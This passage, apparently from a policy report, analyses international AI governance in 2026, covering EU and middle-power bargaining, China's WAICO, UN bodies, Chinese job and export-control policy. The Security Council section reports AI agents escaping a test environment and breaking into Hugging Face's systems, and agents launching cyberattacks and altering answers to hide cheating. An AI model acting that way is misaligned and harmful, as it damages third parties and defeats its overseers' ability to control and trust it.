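The postponement and the September speech are easier to reconcile than Vranken suggests. High-risk rules impose costs on European manufacturers, banks and employers, who objected. A slowdown at the frontier would affect foreign companies, several of which had asked for it. Domestic politics therefore seem to give the EU more room to accept limits on frontier models than rules that European businesses have to pay for. This is fairly good for the prospects of an international agreement, which would mainly concern frontier models. Those prospects would worsen if European companies reached the frontier themselves, and Macron and others are spending heavily to help them get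 there.

### One bloc or many deals?

These countries cooperated a good deal in the autumn of 2026. Carney was in Strasbourg to hear von der Leyen propose a new "associate member" status for Canada, according to the Commission's summary of the *State of the Union Address 2026*. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work together on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

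To bargain as a bloc, governments would have to make a common demand of Washington, attach a consequence to it, and refuse better terms offered to one of them alone. None of the agreements in 2026 did that. In June each government asked for its own access to Anthropic's models, and in November the Paris Call made no demand of the United States.

On trade, where the American threats were most concrete, they had already settled separately:

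- **Canada** planned a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.
- **The European Union** accepted a 15 percent duty on most of its exports to the United States in the summer of 2025, and von der Leyen defended the deal that September as a way to limit the damage from Trump's tariffs (Fortune (2025)).
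- **Britain** signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025. American officials suspended it within three months, reportedly because they wanted concessions on Britain's digital tax and food standards.

The Canadian case is the clearest example of a threat changing a policy. The pressure came through a known channel, and Canada, which had defended the tax until then, changed course within days. The dispute concerned a tax, not AI safety, but other governments could see that rules affecting American technology companies might reduce their exports. In August 2025 Trump explicitly threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies.

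Tariffs seem to affect governments differently from losing access to an AI model. A tariff hurts carmakers and farmers who already sell to the United States and know what they stand to lose. They can complain to their own government immediately, and their complaints encourage it to settle quickly. Carney reassured Canadians in June that 85 percent of their exports to the United States were still free of tariffs, but those exports are also trade that Canada could lose. The harm from losing an AI model is more uncertain and falls on businesses that may have only just begun using it. Governments responded to that loss by asking for access back and spending more on alternatives.

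Neither threat stopped them from calling for AI safety, but both may have affected what they were willing to ask for. To force a slowdown, the EU could make access to its market conditional on one, but none of the proposals of 2026 went that far. Chatham House argues that middle powers' anxiety about getting frontier AI has made them less keen on strict governance. Their behaviour fits this explanation, but it would also fit if they had never wanted strict rules.

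Britain is the hardest to place in either camp. Within a week of the Paris meeting, it and Japan were working with the United States on the security of AI supply chains (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Chatham House describes Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement of this kind, as a coalition based on what each member can supply rather than on shared democratic principles. Even Britain's effort to become less dependent has American connections. Liu mentions that its Sovereign AI unit, which works like a venture capital fund, invested in the drug design company Isomorphic Labs, a subsidiary of Google's owner, Alphabet.

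Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so Britain would need the consent of the two governments that did not join the Paris Call. AI companies may be easier to persuade. In early December, Google and Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing ten principles for responsible AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A non-profit foundation drafted the principles in about two months.

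## Developing countries, the United Nations and China's AI cooperation organisation

Most governments did not attend the G7 lunch in Evian or sign the Paris Call. Few of their countries have companies near the AI frontier, and they do much of their AI diplomacy at the United Nations. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate there, said 128 delegations raised AI in September 2026, up from five four years earlier. His figures come from *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News.

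Leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America mentioned the year's AI safety breaches, but many were more concerned about being left out. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users". She also objected to them being given standards they had little part in writing.

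### What exclusion could cost

According to the World Bank, AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects far less, estimating that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. A finance minister who believes the World Bank will see any long delay in getting AI as a disaster, but one who believes the IMF has less reason to worry and might get more from spending the money on power lines instead.

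Chatham House observes that most developing countries have no frontier models of their own and depend on technology from the United States or China. Many therefore care more about getting AI than about writing their own rules for it. In practice they want:

- advanced chips, whose sale abroad the United States can restrict
- open models, meaning ones with downloadable weights, which they can adapt to local languages
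- training for engineers and officials
- safety rules that do not shut out countries that start late

Rapid AI progress can hurt these countries too. India's IT services industry employs more than five million people, many of whom do the kind of office and programming work that AI is becoming able to do. Slower development of frontier AI would give India time to adjust, and poorer countries time to build power supplies and train people while existing models got cheaper.

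So whether a developing country opposes a slowdown should depend on what the rules restrict. A limit on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would affect a few companies, mostly American and Chinese. MIRI's draft treaty would put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility, and a good university in Kenya or Vietnam might well want a cluster of that size. A ban on releasing model weights would deprive poor countries of the models they can most easily afford.

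The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a useful precedent. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required all other members not to acquire any. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. Pakistan did not sign either, and both countries later built bombs. But the treaty also promised members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every other country joined. An AI agreement might similarly win over developing countries by offering models, chips or training in return for accepting limits, an inducement that Putnam calls a side-payment.

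Access to AI can also make a country dependent on its supplier. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* describes a hypothetical Latin American government that buys cameras, facial recognition and predictive policing software from a Chinese or Western consortium on generous credit. When campaigners later ask about false matches, officials tell them the code is a trade secret. If the government pressed the supplier, it would risk losing its financing, technical support and updates.

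### The launch of WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai and signed the agreement that established it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its headquarters will be in the city. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Ishaq Dar, the deputy prime minister and foreign minister, signed for Pakistan, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony.

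SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the organisation's members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, but no major Western democracy is a member.

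SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population share looks high, since ordinary population figures put it at about 40 percent. More than two-fifths of the people in member countries live in China.

WAICO has three priorities:

1. It will help members use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges between governments.
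2. It will match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage them to develop open-source systems together.
3. It will support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents all this as a response to calls for help in closing the digital divide from the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. How much a member gets will depend on money and computing power, and the priorities do not specify an amount for either. The Shanghai AI conference that followed the ceremony also produced two action plans, one on development and one on ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

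WAICO requires little of its members in return. They commit to broad principles such as safe and trustworthy AI, but none of the three priorities limits what a member may build, requires it to admit inspectors or stops it from buying American AI. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council could try to adopt stricter rules later, but it would struggle to enforce them because WAICO promises to respect national sovereignty.

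SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards in practice. This could happen without any formal obligation if engineers who trained using Chinese models later write their governments' purchasing rules to suit those models. Switching would then be expensive.

### The UN's panel and its Geneva dialogue

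The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess and report on the evidence about AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other groups. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, shortly before the ceremony in Shanghai.

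In a speech in Geneva on 6 July, Guterres called for harmonised AI rules worldwide. He wanted the rules to put children's safety first, and worried that a few countries and companies held too much power over AI, according to Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026).

| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts | All UN members | 37 member states |
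| Main work | Assessing evidence about AI | Discussion once a year | Training, joint research and finding suppliers |
| Limits on members' AI | None | None | None among its priorities |

All three leave governments free to do as they like. Chatham House doubts that the UN can override states on technology. It also says that the UN's habit of seeking consensus tends to limit agreements to what the least willing member will accept, and that spending cuts have left it short of technical staff. A government that lacks computing power may prefer WAICO because it promises practical help, while the UN bodies provide advice and a place to talk.

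Countries can support both WAICO and the UN's Geneva dialogue. Dar praised both in a single speech in September, and Guterres's presence in Shanghai made it harder to portray the Chinese organisation as a rival to the UN.

### The Security Council session of 23 September

The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, which the General Assembly generally cannot. It has 15 members, and five of them (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto a resolution. France held the presidency in September and convened a meeting on AI and international security. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

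In July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests. The heads of all three companies spoke to the Council, as did Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

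Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks over the summer and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people see AI companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, and called for governments to license frontier AI.

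Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, followed by a global system of alerts about dangerous incidents (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He thought the danger was serious enough for the UN Security Council to address, not just economic or technology ministries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

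Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that rival countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again (Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026)).

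Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend their systems against the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead.

Amodei's ban is the easiest of these proposals to accept, partly because it would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits biological weapons, however a country makes them, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would add something if governments also agreed on how to test whether models can help build a weapon. Verification would then be the main difficulty, and Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

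Delangue's story complicates the case for controlling powerful models by keeping them closed. A hospital in Dakar that comes under attack may find, as he did, that the safest American model refuses to help but an open Chinese one will. However, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the openness that helped Hugging Face would make Bengio's licences much harder to enforce. Roytburg also points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI favour.

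### Pakistan's warning

At the same meeting, Dar warned that safety measures must not be used to deny countries technology, which Roytburg took as a veiled attack on American export controls on chips. Dar also responded to Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", which von der Leyen had taken up a week earlier. He said pacing should not become a new form of gatekeeping, because a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back. Decisions about uncontrolled AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

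Dar supported limits on AI in this speech. He said that people must be able to restrict the speed and nature of its future capabilities, and he asked for guardrails and for measures to prevent accidental escalation between armed forces. He wanted every country to take part, under the UN, in deciding what the limits should be. A slowdown that Amodei, Altman and the American government arranged among themselves would not meet that demand, even if it made Pakistan safer.

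Pakistan has particular reasons to worry about military AI because it borders India and both countries have nuclear weapons. A warning system that hurried either government into a decision could be catastrophic. In November, Pakistan's envoy told the Security Council that nuclear decisions must remain strictly under human control (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026).

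Pakistan took this position before WAICO had any members and before the June order against Anthropic. In September 2025, it asked for AI to be regulated under the UN Charter and warned that AI "must not become a tool of coercion", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025). The events of 2026 gave Pakistan better examples, and Amodei's essay gave it a specific proposal to object to.

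### Trump's speech and Guterres's deadline

The day before the Security Council met, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it through new global governance. He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share the benefits. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

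The American position at the UN was a year old by then, and neither the summer's incidents nor growing public hostility to AI had yet changed it. *The ascent of AI diplomacy* (2025), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes Kratsios telling the UN in September 2025 that global AI governance was a path to mass control and lost freedom.

Trump was suspicious of the safety proposals that week because he objected to foreigners having a say over American AI. Dar was suspicious of them too, but his objection was to Americans deciding for everyone else. Giving the UN real authority to satisfy Pakistan would make an agreement even less acceptable to Trump.

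On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The General Assembly could pass a text by majority, as it did when it appointed the panel over American objections. That would give most of the world a common position, but it would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States could veto a binding resolution in the Security Council. If Guterres seeks consensus instead, the framework will probably be vague enough for Washington to ignore.

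A weak text could still be of some use. Governments could, for instance, agree on what counts as a serious incident and add the obligations under a later, more willing American president. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but had not yet "been kicked out of the car".

### India, Brazil and the New Delhi summit

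India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley, and the first in a developing country. India made the spread of AI's benefits the central theme. More than 80 governments, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the closing declaration. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit a year earlier.

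The New Delhi text was voluntary and dealt largely with sharing AI resources, so it required nothing of Washington or Beijing. Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. In Putnam's terms, both great powers can accept a declaration about access at home, but they could not accept the Paris Call in November, which asked signatories to submit to outside evaluation and share warnings. Developing countries can therefore easily get signatures for what they most want, but Washington and Beijing may sign readily because nobody can hold them to the promise.

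During the summit India joined Pax Silica, the American-led arrangement on AI supply chains. In June Modi went to Evian to ask for wider access to American models. Unsurprisingly, India did not join WAICO. It has a disputed border with China, where fighting killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. India also wants to speak for developing countries itself, which would be hard to do as a member of an organisation based in Shanghai.

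Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports that Brazil instead became a founding member of WAICO. Brazil had hosted the July 2025 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, which issued a statement calling for AI governance centred on the UN. Joining WAICO was consistent with that statement because WAICO also says it supports the UN. Modern Diplomacy suggests that Brazil could train open models in Portuguese on regional data and act as a bridge between the countries that produce AI and the developing countries that use it. Brazil would need American and Chinese suppliers for that, and WAICO membership does not stop it from using both.

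The great powers court India for its enormous market and many software engineers, and Brazil for its diplomatic weight in Latin America. Both countries gain from this, as Leicht's comparison of AI with oil would predict, provided neither supplier makes them choose. India has moved closer to the United States and Brazil has joined China's organisation, but neither has promised to buy from only one side.

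### Does China gain from resentment of the United States?

The claim that it does is plausible. The United States restricts chips, cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June and dismisses rules at the UN, while China releases open models and offers training. Pew's finding that many countries now view China more favourably than the United States is consistent with this. China can also use WAICO to present itself as the power that shares AI.

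The timing only weakly supports the claim. On 17 June, five days after the order against Anthropic, CGTN reported that the Chinese government was speeding up work to establish WAICO. That looks like an attempt to take advantage of the order, but China had proposed the organisation almost a year earlier, and the Shanghai conference in July was an obvious occasion to launch it. WAICO might well have started on the same day with the same members even without Lutnick's letter.

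Brazil and India provide a rough test of whether resentment of the United States pushes countries towards China. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many goods from both countries to 50 percent, giving both good reason for resentment. Brazil then joined WAICO and India joined Pax Silica. Two cases cannot settle the question, and tariffs are only one kind of grievance, but resentment was evidently not enough to push India towards China. Relations with China seem to have mattered more.

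The list of members does not prove much either. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran were at odds with the United States long before anyone proposed WAICO, so their membership hardly counts as a gain for China. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei joined even though they dispute parts of the South China Sea with China. They presumably saw a chance of free training at little risk, and their membership does not show that they have taken China's side.

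Members' next actions would be better evidence. China will have gained something substantial if they buy Chinese systems instead of American ones, adopt Chinese technical standards, or vote with China when the UN drafts Guterres's framework. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington that week, so Dar's complaint about denial of technology did help China. But Pakistan wants chips for its own reasons, and so does India, which is not a member.

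China's popularity as a supplier could also make it harder for Beijing to sign an agreement. If China and the United States agreed to stop releasing the weights of their strongest models, China would have to explain to 36 partners why it was withdrawing what it had offered them. The United States would have less of a problem because its leading companies mostly keep their best models closed already. An agreement that limited the largest training runs but left existing open models available would be easier for China to defend in Shanghai and would answer much of what Dar said in New York.

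## Jobs, censorship and party control behind China's negotiating position

China's leaders work hard to prevent strikes and protests, even though they cannot lose an election. The public matters to an AI agreement only to the extent that party leaders fear the public or want to please it. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, an analysis for the website Lawfare, Wang (2026) argues that Chinese experts may offer advice and citizens may voice worries online, but only within limits the state sets, and that neither group can become an independent source of pressure.

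### How pressure reaches the leadership

Employment targets are the most regular channel for domestic political pressure. For 2026 the central government aims to keep urban unemployment at around 5.5 percent and to create more than 12 million urban jobs, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Provinces and cities also set targets, and an official who misses them may find it harder to advance. These officials must also promote AI. Shenzhen, for example, has a five-year plan to put AI in every household by 2030, as Pirie and Tang (2026) note in *Sustaining human workforces in the AI era*. If a city's factories automate quickly, its mayor could meet the AI goal but miss the employment target.

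Workers can also bring individual disputes to arbitration panels and courts, and the authorities publicise some of the results as models for other cases. Online complaints also inform officials. Wang reports that people can complain about job losses and scams, especially if they frame the problem as one of responsible governance.

Ministries also have different interests. The labour ministry has to worry about unemployment, the industry ministry about growth in AI, and the commerce ministry about trade. They seldom argue in public, and what they publish shows them working together, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a policy was a compromise or had no opposition. In July 2026, for example, the labour ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the National Data Administration jointly called for faster work on assessing AI's effect on jobs, according to Jiemian News' *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系*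 (2026).

Fear of unrest explains much of this, though officials seldom mention it openly. Since Xi came to power in 2012, Wang writes, the government has crushed independent organisations and silenced labour activists. Workers who lose their jobs to AI therefore have no independent union to negotiate for them. That makes organised opposition less likely, but it may also leave the leadership with little warning before angry workers protest.

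### Youth unemployment

In October 2026, 17.2 percent of the urban labour force aged 16 to 24 was unemployed, according to Eastmoney's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The rate was 7.3 percent for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent for those aged 30 to 59. The overall urban rate of 5.1 percent was within the government's target, so the problem is mostly that young people cannot start their careers.

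October was actually an improvement. The youth rate had been 18 percent in September and 0.9 points higher in August, according to Now TV's *9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026), which called the August figure a one-year high. Cheng (2026), in *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, called it a record. Both can be right if the rate was just as high in August 2025. (The record does not go back far. The statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment in 2023, after it passed 21 percent, and later resumed with a measure that leaves out students.)

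It is hard to know how much of this is due to AI. Graduates start looking for work every summer, which pushes the rate up. KPBS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) describes higher costs from the Iran war and a sluggish economy that has squeezed profits. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier. If AI is destroying jobs in large numbers, either other jobs have so far replaced them or the losses do not appear in this figure.

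### Plans that promote AI and jobs together

Beijing has responded by trying to expand both AI and employment. In its annual work report for 2026, the government called for better employment measures in response to AI. In July the labour ministry promised, in its plan for 2026 to 2030, programmes to create jobs in AI, find new work in traditional industries and help people change occupation, according to *拓宽新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (Wu, 2026).

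The most important document so far is a set of 18 guidelines from the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet. It is dated 16 October, and the government released it a week later. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe it as a shift from responding to layoffs towards preventing them. The full text is in the Chinese government website's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026). Among other things, it tells officials to:

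- introduce AI first in dangerous jobs and in occupations that are short of workers
- control the scope and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries
- assess the risk to jobs when they review certain projects that could displace many people
- include job losses from AI in the existing system for preventing mass unemployment

The last of these is the best evidence that the leadership considers job displacement a threat to stability as well as a problem for the people who lose their jobs. The guidelines also call for agencies to handle labour disputes over AI jointly.

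Most of the measures are fairly weak. Companies can ignore the suggested "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers in advance and help them find other work. A project can go ahead despite a bad risk assessment, and officials only have to arrange support for the workers the project displaces. The guidelines set no budget for the measures.

They also call for more AI, with richer eastern regions developing the core industry and central and western regions taking on work such as labelling data and making devices. Officials should create new occupations, such as AI trainer. *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) mentions a national expectation that more than 90 percent of China will be using the next generation of AI devices and agents by 2030. The government is planning for that growth and has not decided to slow AI down overall,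 though it may do so in particular factories.

### The Hangzhou ruling

A worker named Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022. He checked the output of large language models and filtered out illegal or private material, for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). AI then took over his job. When he refused a lower position at 15,000 yuan, the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, a little over a year's pay.

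Zhou wanted more and won at arbitration. The company sued, lost in a district court, and lost again on appeal at the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in late April 2026. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger. The court decided that replacing someone with AI does not qualify. It also found the 40 percent pay cut unreasonable.

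In an earlier case in Beijing, a man who had entered map data by hand since 2009 lost his job after his employer switched to AI. The arbitration panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt the technology and could not make its employee bear the risk. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), the Hangzhou court suggested retraining or a reasonable transfer instead of dismissal.

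These rulings make it more expensive to replace workers but do not prevent it. Zhou was asking for more compensation, not for his job back, and a company that expects large savings may be willing to pay. The rulings also do not help graduates who are never hired, the group with the high unemployment rate. Zhou's job was checking a model's answers, which is the kind of new AI work that Beijing hopes will replace old jobs, so his case is also a problem for the October guidelines.

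### What Chinese people think of AI

In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Wang, who cites the survey, advises against taking the Chinese figure at face value.

Some people may hide their opinions from pollsters because they do not know who will see the answers, and others may answer honestly but have heard little criticism of AI. Wang reports that censors have removed articles calling for access to foreign AI tools, asking whether China is becoming an "AI island", or warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019. When she later warned about big data surveillance and a national internet identity system, the authorities deleted her posts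 and suspended her account.

Criticism about jobs is less restricted. In February 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, published Pirie and Tang's proposal for a tax on AI to fund retraining and a universal basic income. They wrote from outside the mainland's political system and criticised both China and the United States, which probably made the article easier to print. The article still shows that an editor can publish a warning about mass job displacement. A call for workers to organise against a particular Chinese company would be a much harder test of what editors can publish.

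Chinese enthusiasm for AI could still be mostly real. Wang accepts that many people are pragmatic and readily use AI tools that are useful and cheap. But she argues that the quiet also results from state control, and the survey cannot separate the two.

A method called a list experiment could help researchers measure opinions that people hide. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the government is introducing AI too quickly". If, to use invented numbers, the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, then about 40 percent must agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view. Comparing that figure with the answers to a direct question would show how many people were holding back, but not what they would think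 if they could read the censored articles.

The lack of open opposition gives Beijing the wide win-set that Putnam expects of an insulated leadership. It also leaves other governments with less protection if China breaks its promises. An American company that secretly exceeded a limit would have to worry about journalists, lawsuits and employees who talk to Congress. A Chinese company has much less to fear from them, so an agreement would depend more on inspections.

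### From jobs to positions abroad

Chinese job fears are less closely linked to Chinese diplomacy than one might expect. Beijing can slow the use of AI in a garment factory without asking anything of the United States. The October guidelines concern how employers use AI and do not call for any agreement with other countries. An international agreement on frontier AI would mainly concern how companies develop it.

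This could change if American companies automated quickly and undercut Chinese exporters, because careful adoption would then itself lead to job losses in China. Beijing might then want other countries to slow down too. So far, though, its main economic demand has been for chips.

American-led controls keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In January 2025 the commerce ministry condemned new American rules on AI exports and promised to defend China's interests, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). Xi's September 2026 request for looser controls is much more consistent with Chinese industrial policy than with any wish for restraint. In 2017 the government set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and officials who expect AI to bring growth and jobs need computing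 power to deliver them. Chinese chipmakers may be less keen on looser controls, since the current ones protect them from competition with Nvidia.

China's call to keep AI under human control is easier to connect to domestic politics, but it may mean something different in China than in the United States. It overlaps partly with American concerns. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this the most significant advance in the two countries' AI talks up to that point. But Chinese law also requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are central to Beijing's idea of AI safety. Chinese negotiators are therefore also thinking of chatbots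 that discuss Tiananmen, not only the runaway models that American negotiators might have in mind.

The party also keeps its AI companies under control. Wang describes how the authorities barred executives of the company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and later blocked the deal. American companies can lobby publicly against limits on AI, and some do, but Chinese companies have to make their case quietly. The export rules Beijing proposed in October suggest that officials do listen to them.

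### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the date on the employment guidelines, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three involve AI, and the others involve solar power and biomedicine. The ministry did not connect the controls to jobs in its explanation, so the shared date is probably a coincidence.

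China would ban some of these exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Other exports would need a licence. According to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), these could include models with certain world-leading capabilities or with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

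| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Export technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Release AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |

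*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) gives the commerce ministry's explanation of these rules. China's approach to remote use is the opposite of the one Lutnick took in June. Under the Chinese draft, a customer in Berlin could keep using the largest Chinese models over the internet, though Beijing could still cut off that access later by other means.

The exemptions suit Chinese companies, which earn money from foreign users and win customers through open models. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks since June involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, where options included keeping the most capable future models in China. The published draft is milder than that, perhaps because the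 companies objected, though officials may never have favoured the strictest option.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Registration seems quick for now, but it gives the government a record of who is exporting what, and a licensing system would let the government refuse permission to export later.

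The ministry called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw it as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over AI and other technologies. Retaliation would have a precedent. When China restricted rare earth exports in October 2025, a ministry spokesman presented the measure partly as an answer to American controls issued ten days earlier, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). A draft is also useful in negotiations, because Beijing can soften it in exchange for concessions without repealing a law.

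### Three explanations for the cooperative language

The ministry justified the controls as a way of "ensuring that AI remains under human control". It also offered to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Language like this has at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

China's negotiating position may reflect real concern about safety and stability. The party dislikes anything it cannot control, and an AI that escaped its developers or put millions of people out of work would be an obvious example. The employment guidelines support this explanation because they are aimed at Chinese officials and would slow some companies down. The export draft is weaker support because a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code would leave Chinese agencies free to develop it.

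Beijing clearly wants to narrow the gap with American AI, but there is less evidence that it hopes to do so through safety rules. American models are still ahead, so a general slowdown would give China time to catch up. However, China's main request is for chips, which would speed up its own development without slowing anyone else's.

The same statement also appealed to third countries by promising support for developing countries and easier technology exports among members of WAICO. These promises make China look more generous than the United States, though they do not make AI safer. Camp and Bachman also describe a disagreement between the two governments over the role of the United Nations, on which China's position is closer to that of most developing countries.

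These explanations lead to different predictions about what China would do when its aims conflict:

| Situation | Real concern | Slowing a rival | Appeal to third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States offers mutual limits with inspections | Accepts inspections in China too | Wants the limits but resists inspections | Prefers a public agreement at the UN |
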